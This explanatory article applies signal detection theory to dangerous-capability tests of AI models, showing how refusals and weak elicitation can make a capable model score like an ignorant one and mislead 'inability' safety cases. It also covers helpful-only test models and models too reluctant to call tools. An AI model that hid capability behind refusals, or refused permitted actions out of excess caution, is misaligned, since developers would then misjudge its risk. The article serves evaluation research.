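# Discrimination and response bias in tests of dangerous AI capabilities

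## What a dangerous-capability test measures and what its score can hide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by troubleshooting laboratory work on a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests during training and before release, and outside testers and government institutes run their own. Alignment evaluations instead test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that a model can be obedient but dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, or disobedient but harmless.

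A developer that finds a dangerous ability is supposed to add safeguards, so the score can affect whether a model gets them. A low score can have two different causes. One is poor discrimination, which means the model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The other is response bias, a readiness or reluctance to give a certain response that does not depend on how well the model tells the cases apart.

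In a hypothetical test, two models each answer 35 of the same 100 questions on hazardous knowledge correctly. Model A gets the other 65 wrong, while Model B refuses 40 and gets 25 wrong. A developer who counts only correct answers will report 35% for both, though B was right on 58% of the questions it answered and A on only 35%. These figures alone don't establish whether the models differ in ability.

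Any estimate of B's knowledge depends on why it refused 40 questions. If it could have answered them all correctly but refused because the topics were hazardous, it knows the answers to 75 questions. If it refused because it had no idea of the answers, it knows at most 35. A's score is almost as hard to interpret. With four options per question, blind guessing would get about 25 right, so 35 looks like very little knowledge. But A would get the same score whether it rated the right option a close second on most of the questions it missed or rated the options more or less at random.

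Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with its predecessor, Mythos 5, on ordinary factual questions without access to reference material. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Counting only correct answers would have shown an improvement, but its net accuracy score was slightly lower, within the margin of error.

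### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens t₁ to tₙ, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

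P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, even from a model that is accurate on the subject, because there are so many ways to word it. Whoever runs the model can flatten or sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token.

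A model can score 0, 0.30 or 1 on the same question, depending on how the tester turns its token probabilities into an answer. Suppose the right answer to a four-choice question is B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.30, A 0.15, C 0.10, D 0.05, and a token that begins a refusal 0.40. At temperature zero, the model always refuses and scores 0. With ordinary sampling, it answers correctly in about 30 runs out of 100, for an average score of about 0.30. If the tester ignores the refusal token and compares only the four letters, B is the most probable and the model scores 1.

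The first two of those numbers are generation scores, meaning the share of tasks on which the model's own freely produced output is correct. The last comes from a scoring function, which is any rule that uses the model to give each candidate answer a number. Here the number is the letter's probability, but it could also come from the model's internal states. Recent models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning sampled in that run. Two runs can therefore end in different answers, each with a probability near 1.

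### The forms a test can take

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to run because a program can grade them. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public set of several thousand four-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has expert-written questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology, many of them with images. The VCT measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a misuse from start to finish, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes alongside its results. Developers also run different versions of the VCT. The Beam results cover only questions without images, while Anthropic runs a version that includes them.

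On short-answer questions, the model writes a word, a number or a few sentences instead of choosing from a list of options. A grader, often another model, compares the reply with a reference answer.

In a long agentic task, the model uses software tools to work through many steps, and a single early error can make the whole attempt fail. Cybersecurity testers often borrow from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic also has long agentic virology tasks, which it scores from end to end.

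Prediction tasks are closer to statistics, because the model forecasts a measurable property and the tester compares its forecasts with known results. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model predicts whether altered versions of a virus shell will package properly, and Anthropic compares its performance with that of specialised protein models.

Uplift trials compare what people achieve with a model to what they achieve without it. They can give a very different impression from a written test. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late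 2026.

A high score can overstate a model's capability. The model may solve a task from memory because the solution was in its training data. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with software vulnerabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, concede that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge. They are more confident about low scores, and write that a model that does badly on WMDP "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That is a fair first guess for model A in the invented case, but drawing the same conclusion about model B requires a further claim about the 40 refusals.

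### Refusal, elicitation and helpful-only models

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which is a useful safeguard in public use. But a capability test is meant to show what a model could do for someone who got past the refusals, and a refusal gives the tester no evidence about that.

The remedy is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to bring out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can lower a score even when the model never refuses. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, in the public log of changes to its safety policy, that some tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers). The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

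Developers counter refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version with most of its refusal behaviour removed. Anthropic found that red teaming (in which experts probe a model for harmful help), uplift trials and several automated biology tests of Mythos 5.1 were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so it took several of the scores from a helpful-only version instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also calls for testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, at the highest capability settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and manages its steps).

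This is better than testing the public product, but it has limitations. Anthropic's helpful-only version was an earlier snapshot of the model, not the final one. It still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not change its conclusions. Red-team reviewers also found badly calibrated advice, such as yield figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic acknowledges that such faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version, so removing refusals may also change the quality of the model's advice.

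AI products can now differ in what they will do even when they have the same abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. A tester who put hazardous questions to both could well record different scores for the same abilities.

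Helpful-only testing would remove most of model B's 40 refusals. It would help little with model A, which never refuses but may still rank answers better than its replies show.

### From a score to a safeguard

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a document that commits them to certain protections once a model becomes capable enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that most of these frameworks describe dangerous capability thresholds and call for comparing test results with them. A capability threshold is a level of ability described in words. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 is the ability to stand in for the scarce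 experts needed to develop novel weapons.

Tests produce scores, so developers need cut-offs that define which scores count as positive. One possible cut-off is the average score of human experts on the same questions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The developer defines the thresholds at which misuse could occur, maps each to a measurable score, and then typically uses the tests to argue that the model falls short and needs no mitigations. They call this an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Response bias can undermine this kind of safety case most directly, because a capable but reluctant model can get the same low score as an incapable one.

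OpenAI runs every model within its framework's scope through automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" fixed in advance. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for deeper study such as expert red teaming or laboratory trials. A model at the level OpenAI calls High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The score is not the only input, since the framework allows for what it calls holistic judgment. But if the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, so a misleadingly low score can end the review.

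### Two detection problems

A dangerous-capability test involves two detection problems that are easy to confuse. The model is the observer in the first, sorting answers, and the developer is the observer in the second, sorting models.

| | Model as observer | Developer as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts | Right answers from wrong ones | Dangerous models from safe ones |
| Evidence | Probabilities and other internal signals | Test scores, expert judgement, user trials |
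| A miss | The model rejects a right answer | The developer releases a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs |
| A false alarm | The model accepts a wrong answer | The developer restricts a harmless model |

Gekker and colleagues consider the consequences of test errors from the developer's perspective. A test that misses a critical capability can lead to very risky decisions. A test that is too strict needlessly limits a useful model, and may have lost its credibility by the time a real danger appears. OpenAI's stated goal of "high precision and high recall" concerns the same two errors. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the tests flag, and precision is the share of flagged models that really are dangerous.

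Developers also have response biases, some of them deliberate. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Without waiting for proof that the model had reached that level, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether its models pass CB-1, and similarly treats them as if they do. Both companies have chosen to risk a false alarm rather than a miss, which seems sensible given the stakes.

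This kind of caution does not improve the measurement, however. If a developer worried about refusals lowers its cut-off from 50 right answers out of 100 to 30, models A and B, which both scored 35, now count as positive. The developer is now more likely to raise the alarm but still can't tell which model knows more, because their scores are the same. To tell them apart, it needs better evidence of how well each model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

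Safeguards could be triggered by the answers a model generates or by how well it discriminates between good and bad answers. One argument for using generated answers is that harm requires an output. A model that could pick a sound plan out of ten but never writes one gives little help to a user who has no plans to show it. But a low generation score may last only until someone finds a better prompt or scaffold, which is a reason to use discrimination instead. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. If the model already has the knowledge, safeguards triggered by generated answers could come too late.

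## How signal detection theory separates discrimination from response bias

Signal detection theory is a statistical account of how an observer decides between two possibilities when the evidence is uncertain. Psychologists took it up in the 1950s to study perception, for example in experiments where listeners reported whether they had heard a faint tone against noise. A listener who is more willing to say yes detects more of the tones but also reports more tones that weren't played, so the number of tones detected doesn't measure how good the listener's hearing is. David Green and John Swets set out the theory in their influential 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. Researchers have since used it to study memory, juries and factory inspection, and it can also describe a language model that sorts right answers from wrong ones.

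### Evidence and the criterion

Suppose a tester shows a model a series of true and false statements, and the model has to accept or reject each one. In signal detection theory, each statement gives the model some amount of evidence, a single number for how true the statement seems. True statements give more evidence on average, but the amount varies enough that some false statements seem truer than some true ones, so the evidence distributions for the two sets overlap.

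The observer accepts a case when its evidence exceeds the criterion and rejects it otherwise. That gives four outcomes:

| | Observer accepts | Observer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| True case | Hit | Miss |
| False case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of true cases that the observer accepts, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of false cases it accepts. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that these two rates fully describe performance on a yes/no task, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA. Lowering the criterion raises both H and FA. An observer can raise H while lowering FA only if it discriminates better, meaning that the distributions overlap less.

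A tester needs false statements as well as true ones, because an observer that accepts everything will score 100% on true statements alone, whether or not it can tell them from false ones.

A change in discrimination needs a different remedy from a change in response bias. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The cause is usually a change in response bias, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors were becoming worse at seeing the faults.

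### Calculating d′ and c

Both measures use a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value z(p) is the point with a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84.

Assume that both evidence distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, and use that standard deviation as the unit. Put the mean of the false cases at 0, the mean of the true cases at d′ and the criterion at k. The share of false cases above k is FA, which gives z(FA) = −k. The share of true cases above k is H, which gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

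d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

An unbiased criterion lies midway between the two means, at d′/2. The measure of response bias, c, is the distance of the actual criterion from that midpoint, k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

A positive c means the observer is reluctant to accept cases as true, and a negative c means it accepts them too readily. A d′ of 0 means it cannot tell true cases from false ones.

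Here are two hypothetical observers:

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate, FA | 0.20 | 0.046 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0 |
| z(FA) | −0.84 | −1.68 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| c | 0 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy with equal numbers of true and false cases | 80% | 73% |

Given 1,000 true and 1,000 false cases, Observer A accepts 800 of the true ones and 200 of the false ones, while Observer B accepts 500 and 46. B's accuracy is 73%, compared with A's 80%, but B distinguishes true cases from false ones equally well and requires more evidence before accepting one. A tester who saw only B's accuracy and assumed no bias would estimate B's d′ at about 1.21 instead of 1.68.

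The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. With only 20 false cases, Observer B would have about a 39% chance of producing no false alarms, which would make its d′ infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases of each kind. If Observer B produced no false alarms and accepted 10 of 20 true cases, its corrected d′ would be 1.98, which is usable but too high.

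Discrimination is harder to measure in an observer that rejects everything, because its hit and false-alarm rates are both 0. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers set d′ to 0 in this case. This is only a convention, so it doesn't prove that a model that refuses every question is ignorant.

### Why forced choice largely removes the bias

In a two-option forced choice, the tester presents a true case and a false case together and asks which is true. The observer picks the case with more evidence, so it needs no criterion, and a general reluctance to accept doesn't affect its choice. Under the same assumptions as before, the share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. Observers A and B would both score 88%.

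Stanislaw and Todorov add the condition that the observer must not favour one of the options in advance. Suppose an observer with the same d′ of 1.68 picks the first option unless the evidence for the second is more than one standard deviation stronger. It will be right 97% of the time when the true case comes first but only 69% when it comes second, for an average of 83%. Putting the true case in each position equally often exposes this bias but doesn't restore the five percentage points of accuracy lost to it.

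### When the two spreads differ

d′ is free of response bias only if the two distributions have the same standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the false cases and 2 for the true cases, and the means are 2 apart. With the criterion at the mean of the false cases, H is 0.84, FA is 0.50 and the usual formula gives a d′ of 1.0. With the criterion at the mean of the true cases, H is 0.50, FA is 0.023 and d′ is 2.0. An observer who uses the second, more cautious criterion therefore appears to discriminate twice as well as one who uses the first, although both have the same evidence.

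Testers cannot detect this problem from a single pair of rates. They need several pairs, which they can get by asking for confidence ratings and treating each level of confidence as a separate criterion. If they plot z(H) against z(FA), the points should fall on a line whose slope is the standard deviation of the false cases divided by that of the true ones. A slope of 1 supports the simple formula, while the example above would give 0.5. An alternative measure, dₐ, is the distance between the means divided by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations. In the example, it is 1.26 wherever the criterion lies.

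### A dispute about grammar

The difference between ability and bias came up in an exchange between linguists in the journal *PNAS*. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half the sentences were, and each model judged every sentence ten times. All three models were right less than 60% of the time, far worse than the 80 people who judged the same sentences, and tended to answer yes.

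Since half the sentences were grammatical, H + FA is twice the share of yes answers, and H − FA is twice the accuracy minus 1. The published figures therefore imply the following values:

| Model | Accuracy | Yes answers | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 0.690 | 0.510 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 0.947 | 0.835 | 0.64 | −1.30 |
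| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% | 0.820 | 0.680 | 0.45 | −0.69 |

The model with the lowest accuracy, text-davinci-003, has the highest d′. The d′ values are rough because they pool very different kinds of sentence and assume equal spreads. Still, discrimination was poor in all three models, so the yes-bias can't fully explain the low scores.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct is a poor test. The model has to know what "grammatically correct" means, whereas a speaker can form good sentences without being able to state the rules. The researchers paired each sentence with a near-copy that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and checked which of the two the model gave the higher probability. This amounts to a forced choice, so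 a tendency to answer "yes" can't affect the score. The models scored at or near the maximum on everything except center embedding (clauses nested inside clauses), where people also did slightly worse than chance.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the original question with the instructions given to the human participants, which asked for one of two letters. The yes-bias disappeared in every model they tried except text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 now did better than the people, but the stated judgements of text-davinci-003 stayed near chance even without the bias, although probability comparisons suggested that it had a good grasp of grammar.

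Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this approach held people and models to different standards and so overestimated the models. Their objection has some merit, because the people had judged sentences one at a time while the probability method compared pairs. But the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes direct questions about grammar as unreliable and liable to understate what models know. The two sides were measuring different abilities. The original test is the relevant one for whether a model can report that a sentence is ungrammatical, but it is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

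### Temperature changes more than the criterion

Psychologists often shift a person's criterion by changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that flattens or sharpens a model's token probabilities, also shifts a language model's criterion. Three small open models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. The study treated correct answers as the true cases and wrong answers as the false ones, and used the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer as the evidence.

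Raising the temperature changed discrimination as well as the criterion. Cacioli measured discrimination with AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on any one criterion, and decided in advance to treat a change of up to 0.016 as no change. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146, depending on the model and the question set. Accuracy fell, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6%, so the rise in AUC was not a gain in knowledge.

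Cacioli's explanation is that temperature changes the answers themselves. A listener hears the same tone whatever the rewards are, but a model at a high temperature produces a different set of right and wrong answers, with more widely spread probabilities. In this part of the study, Cacioli also sorted the answers by probability into fixed bins rather than having the models accept or reject anything, so the shift in c is better read as a change in where the evidence fell than in how cautious the models were.

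The study also shows that discrimination depends heavily on the choice of false cases. When Cacioli compared reference answers with the models' own mistakes, dₐ was close to 0 in most conditions, because the models assigned such high probability to their own wording. With randomly chosen wrong answers, dₐ was between 1.7 and 3.4. A tester who uses implausible wrong answers could therefore greatly overestimate a model's knowledge.

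Cacioli also concludes that instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, mainly moves the criterion. The tuned and untuned versions of Llama-3-8B differed by only 0.055 in dₐ but by 0.48 in c. However, their AUCs were 0.773 and 0.836, a gap about four times the margin that Cacioli had set for temperature. The slopes were below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52, so equal spreads are a bad assumption. For the untuned model, the fitted ratio of the spreads and the slope gave opposite results for which spread was larger, which is a reason to trust the AUCs more than dₐ. The automatic grader also missed about 30% of correct answers in a human spot-check.

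### Warning a model about risk

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, used a method closer to the rewards and penalties given to people. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers, S1 and S2. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The prompt described a high risk in answering S1, a high risk in answering S2, or no risk. Each condition had at least 10,000 trials, and the model's answers did not affect which sentences it was shown.

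The table gives c for risk on S1, no stated risk, and risk on S2, in that order. A positive value means reluctance to answer S2, and a negative value means reluctance to answer S1.

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | −0.63, 0.25, 0.93 | 0.14, 0.21, 0.31 | 0.14, 0.39, 0.70 |
| Speech or writing | −1.21, −0.13, 1.00 | −0.43, 0.05, 0.23 | −0.27, 0.17, 0.15 |
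| Missing "the" | −1.43, −0.03, 0.77 | 0.39, 0.36, 0.83 | 0.12, 0.21, 0.57 |

GPT-5's response bias shifted away from the risky answer in every task. The other two models usually shifted in the same direction, but less. A plain-language warning can evidently change response bias a great deal, though the size of the change depends on the model.

Discrimination mostly held steady across risk conditions. Of 27 comparisons of d′, 19 showed no significant difference and four showed differences too small or uncertain to matter in practice. The other four showed differences of 13% to 41%. The largest was for GPT-5 on the missing "the", between no stated risk and risk on S1, where its criterion also moved furthest. GPT-5 may have discriminated differently under the warning, but unequal spreads would also make d′ change as the criterion moved, and one pair of rates per condition isn't enough to rule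 that out.

### FlipAct and the decision to act

An AI agent has to decide whether to act before it decides how. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a real counterpart to Observers A and B in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* ("sensitivity" is the psychologists' word for discrimination). On a benchmark of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracies (the average of H and 1 − FA) of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

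Such a benchmark only reveals a model's criterion relative to its own mix of examples. Dong and colleagues built FlipAct to put every model on one scale. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A rule gives the action a score, s, from −3 to +3, for how much closer it brings the situation to normal. A humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one, so a model that knows what a humidifier does must still take account of the room. They then fit a curve to the share of questions on which the model says yes:

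P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − τ)))

The slope of the curve, a, measures discrimination. The score at which the curve crosses one half, τ, measures the criterion. Of the 44 open models tested, 21 had a well-determined criterion with reasoning switched off, and 18 of those were too reluctant to act. Within a model family, larger models generally discriminated better. The criterion was less predictable, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

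Part of this reluctance was a tendency to answer "no". When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, four of the 16 models showed almost no reluctance to act beyond that tendency. The other twelve remained conservative. A tester who asks every question in one direction can't separate reluctance to act from a tendency to answer "no".

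The researchers also tried to move the criterion alone. They shifted four models' internal activity in a direction associated with answering yes, then trained a copy of each model to reproduce the shifted answers without the intervention. The criterion moved towards acting in all four, though the change in gemma-3-12b fell just short of statistical significance. No change in slope was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the slope stayed the same. A stricter test showed that the slope changed by no more than 0.12 in two models, but it was inconclusive for the other two. In one of those, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the slope fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Better evidence that discrimination stayed about the same comes from five other benchmarks, where AUC stayed within 0.02 of its starting value.

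Training the models on the correct answers had a different effect. It raised the slope sharply and also brought the criterion close to zero.

FlipAct's two measures are not fully separate even in theory, because τ behaves like c divided by d′ and so tends towards zero as discrimination improves. A model's criterion on FlipAct also did not predict its criterion on most other benchmarks. A developer therefore can't safely measure a model's caution on harmless questions and use the result to correct its score on hazardous ones.

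### Independence has to be tested

The main objection to this method is that its formulas return a d′ and a c for almost any pair of rates, whether or not the observer has two separate properties. Changing a model's prompt, temperature or training may change both measures. In Cacioli's study, a prompt that urged caution barely moved the criterion but lowered dₐ by 0.11 to 0.25.

Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, explains that researchers can test whether discrimination is independent of bias by changing motivation while keeping the people and stimuli the same. In a very large number of experiments on perception and memory that compared separate conditions, discrimination stayed constant as bias changed. Discrimination measures taken from confidence ratings, however, generally vary somewhat with the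 level of confidence. The psychologist J. D. Balakrishnan argued that the standard measures were fatally flawed. Kornbrot reanalysed one of Balakrishnan's data sets, from four participants, and found that measures based on areas under the ROC curve were the most consistent. This result supports signal detection theory in general more than d′ in particular.

For language models, the equivalent test is to hold the right and wrong answers fixed, change one thing about the model or its instructions, and compare whole ROC curves instead of single pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. The tester should also decide beforehand how large a change in discrimination would matter, because a small study can miss a real change.

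Helpful-only models need this check too, because removing refusals may also affect how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones. A developer should show that the helpful-only model and the public model separate the same right and wrong answers equally well before attributing the difference in their scores to response bias.

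## The area under the ROC curve as a Wilcoxon statistic

A tester can compare the ROC curves of two versions of a model to check whether they separate the same right and wrong answers equally well. An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. AUC equals the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score. A tester can therefore calculate it by counting pairs, without assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution.

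### Building the curve

Suppose a scoring function scores three correct answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four wrong answers at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the criterion above 0.9, no answer passes. As the criterion drops past one answer at a time, each correct answer that passes raises the hit rate by 1/3, and each wrong one raises the false-alarm rate by 1/4.

| Criterion | Answer that now passes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
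|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | Correct | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Wrong | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | Correct | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | Wrong | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | Correct | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | Wrong | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.2 | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

On a graph, these points form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right, which goes up for each correct answer and right for each wrong one. The area underneath consists of four columns, one for each wrong answer, each 1/4 wide. Their heights are 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, so the total area is 0.75.

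Scores unrelated to correctness give a curve close to the diagonal and an area of about 0.5. An area of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and an area below 0.5 means the wrong answers tend to score higher.

### Why the area counts pairs

The height of a column is the share of correct answers that score higher than its wrong answer, since those are the ones that had already passed when the criterion reached it. With m correct and n wrong answers, a wrong answer with k correct answers above it has a column of height k/m, width 1/n and area k/(mn). The total area is therefore the number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one, divided by mn, the total number of pairs. In the example, one correct answer scores higher than the wrong answer at 0.7, two score higher than the one at 0.5, and three score higher than each of the other two.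 That makes 9 of 12 pairs, or an area of 0.75.

If a correct and a wrong answer have the same score, they pass the criterion together and the curve moves diagonally. The diagonal cuts that pair's rectangle in half, so the pair counts as half a win:

AUC = (pairs the correct answer wins + ½ × tied pairs) / (mn)

Statisticians already used this quantity to compare two groups. In 1945 Frank Wilcoxon published a rank-based test of whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in the other. Henry Mann and Donald Whitney developed an equivalent test in 1947. Their statistic, U, is the number of pairs, with one value from each group, in which the first group's value is larger.

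To get U from the ranks, number the seven scores from lowest to highest. The correct answers have ranks 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 15. Each of these ranks is the number of wrong answers below that correct answer, plus its position among the correct answers. The positions always add up to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so the number of wins is 15 − 6 = 9. In general, if R is the sum of the correct answers' ranks,

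U = R − m(m + 1)/2 and AUC = U/(mn)

Tied answers each take the average of the ranks they occupy.

The Wilcoxon test also gives the probability of getting at least this many wins by chance. There are 35 ways to place three correct answers among seven ranks, and seven of them produce nine or more wins, so a scoring function with no discrimination would do this well one time in five.

Green and Swets showed that the area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals an observer's accuracy in a two-option forced choice. *The area above the ordinal dominance graph* (Bamber, 1975) connected the area with the Mann–Whitney statistic, and *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained the result to radiologists. In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans on a five-point scale. Pairing each abnormal scan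 with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating in 310. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (2,487 + 155)/2,958, or 0.893.

A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. The areas differ because a five-point scale gives only a few points on the curve, and the straight lines between them cut off some of the area. A yes-or-no score is the extreme case. If the scoring function in the first example returned only whether each answer reached 0.5, the AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.58, which is the balanced accuracy at that criterion. Full scores are therefore better for measuring discrimination.

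### What leaves the area unchanged

Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, any change that preserves the order does not change AUC. Squaring the scores in the example gives 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16 for the correct answers and 0.49, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 for the wrong ones. The correct answer still has the higher score in nine of the 12 pairs. But with the criterion fixed at 0.5, the number of answers that pass falls from four to one, the hit rate from 2/3 to 1/3, and the false-alarm rate from 1/2 to 0.

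This makes AUC useful for a model that has become more cautious. If training lowers the model's confidence in every answer without changing their order, the model will accept fewer answers but its AUC will stay the same. However, AUC is free of response bias only to the extent that the bias affects all the answers in the comparison in the same way. Training that lowers confidence on some topics and not others can change the order, as can training that affects correct answers more than wrong ones.

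### From d′ to AUC

Under the equal-spread normal assumptions behind d′, AUC follows from d′ in a few steps. Draw one true case with evidence X and one false case with evidence Y. X has mean d′, Y has mean 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The difference X − Y is then normal with mean d′. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The true case wins when the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

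AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Observers A and B both had a d′ of 1.68, so each has an AUC of about 0.88, the same as their forced-choice accuracy. Their different criteria only put them at different points on the same curve.

If the spreads differ, the variance of X − Y is the sum of the two variances, so the AUC is Φ applied to the distance between the means divided by the square root of that sum. In the earlier example of unequal spreads, with means 2 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the AUC is Φ(2/√5), or 0.81. Converting the two misleading d′ values, 1.0 and 2.0, would have given AUCs of 0.76 and 0.92.

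The link between the area under the curve and forced choice doesn't require normal distributions. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, proves it by cutting the area into thin horizontal slices. The height of a slice is the small share of true cases with evidence close to some value. Its width, measured from the curve to the right-hand edge of the graph, is the share of false cases below that value. Adding up the slices gives the chance that a random false case has weaker evidence than a random true one. Landy notes that bias towards one option is common in forced-choice experiments. Calculating AUC from separately scored answers avoids this bias because a program makes the comparisons.

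### How uncertain the area is

Scoring 25 correct and 25 wrong answers produces 625 pairs, which sounds like a lot of evidence. The pairs overlap, however, because each answer appears in 25 of them. If one wrong answer happens to have a very high score, it can spoil 25 pairs at once. Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that allows for this. Writing A for the AUC,

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

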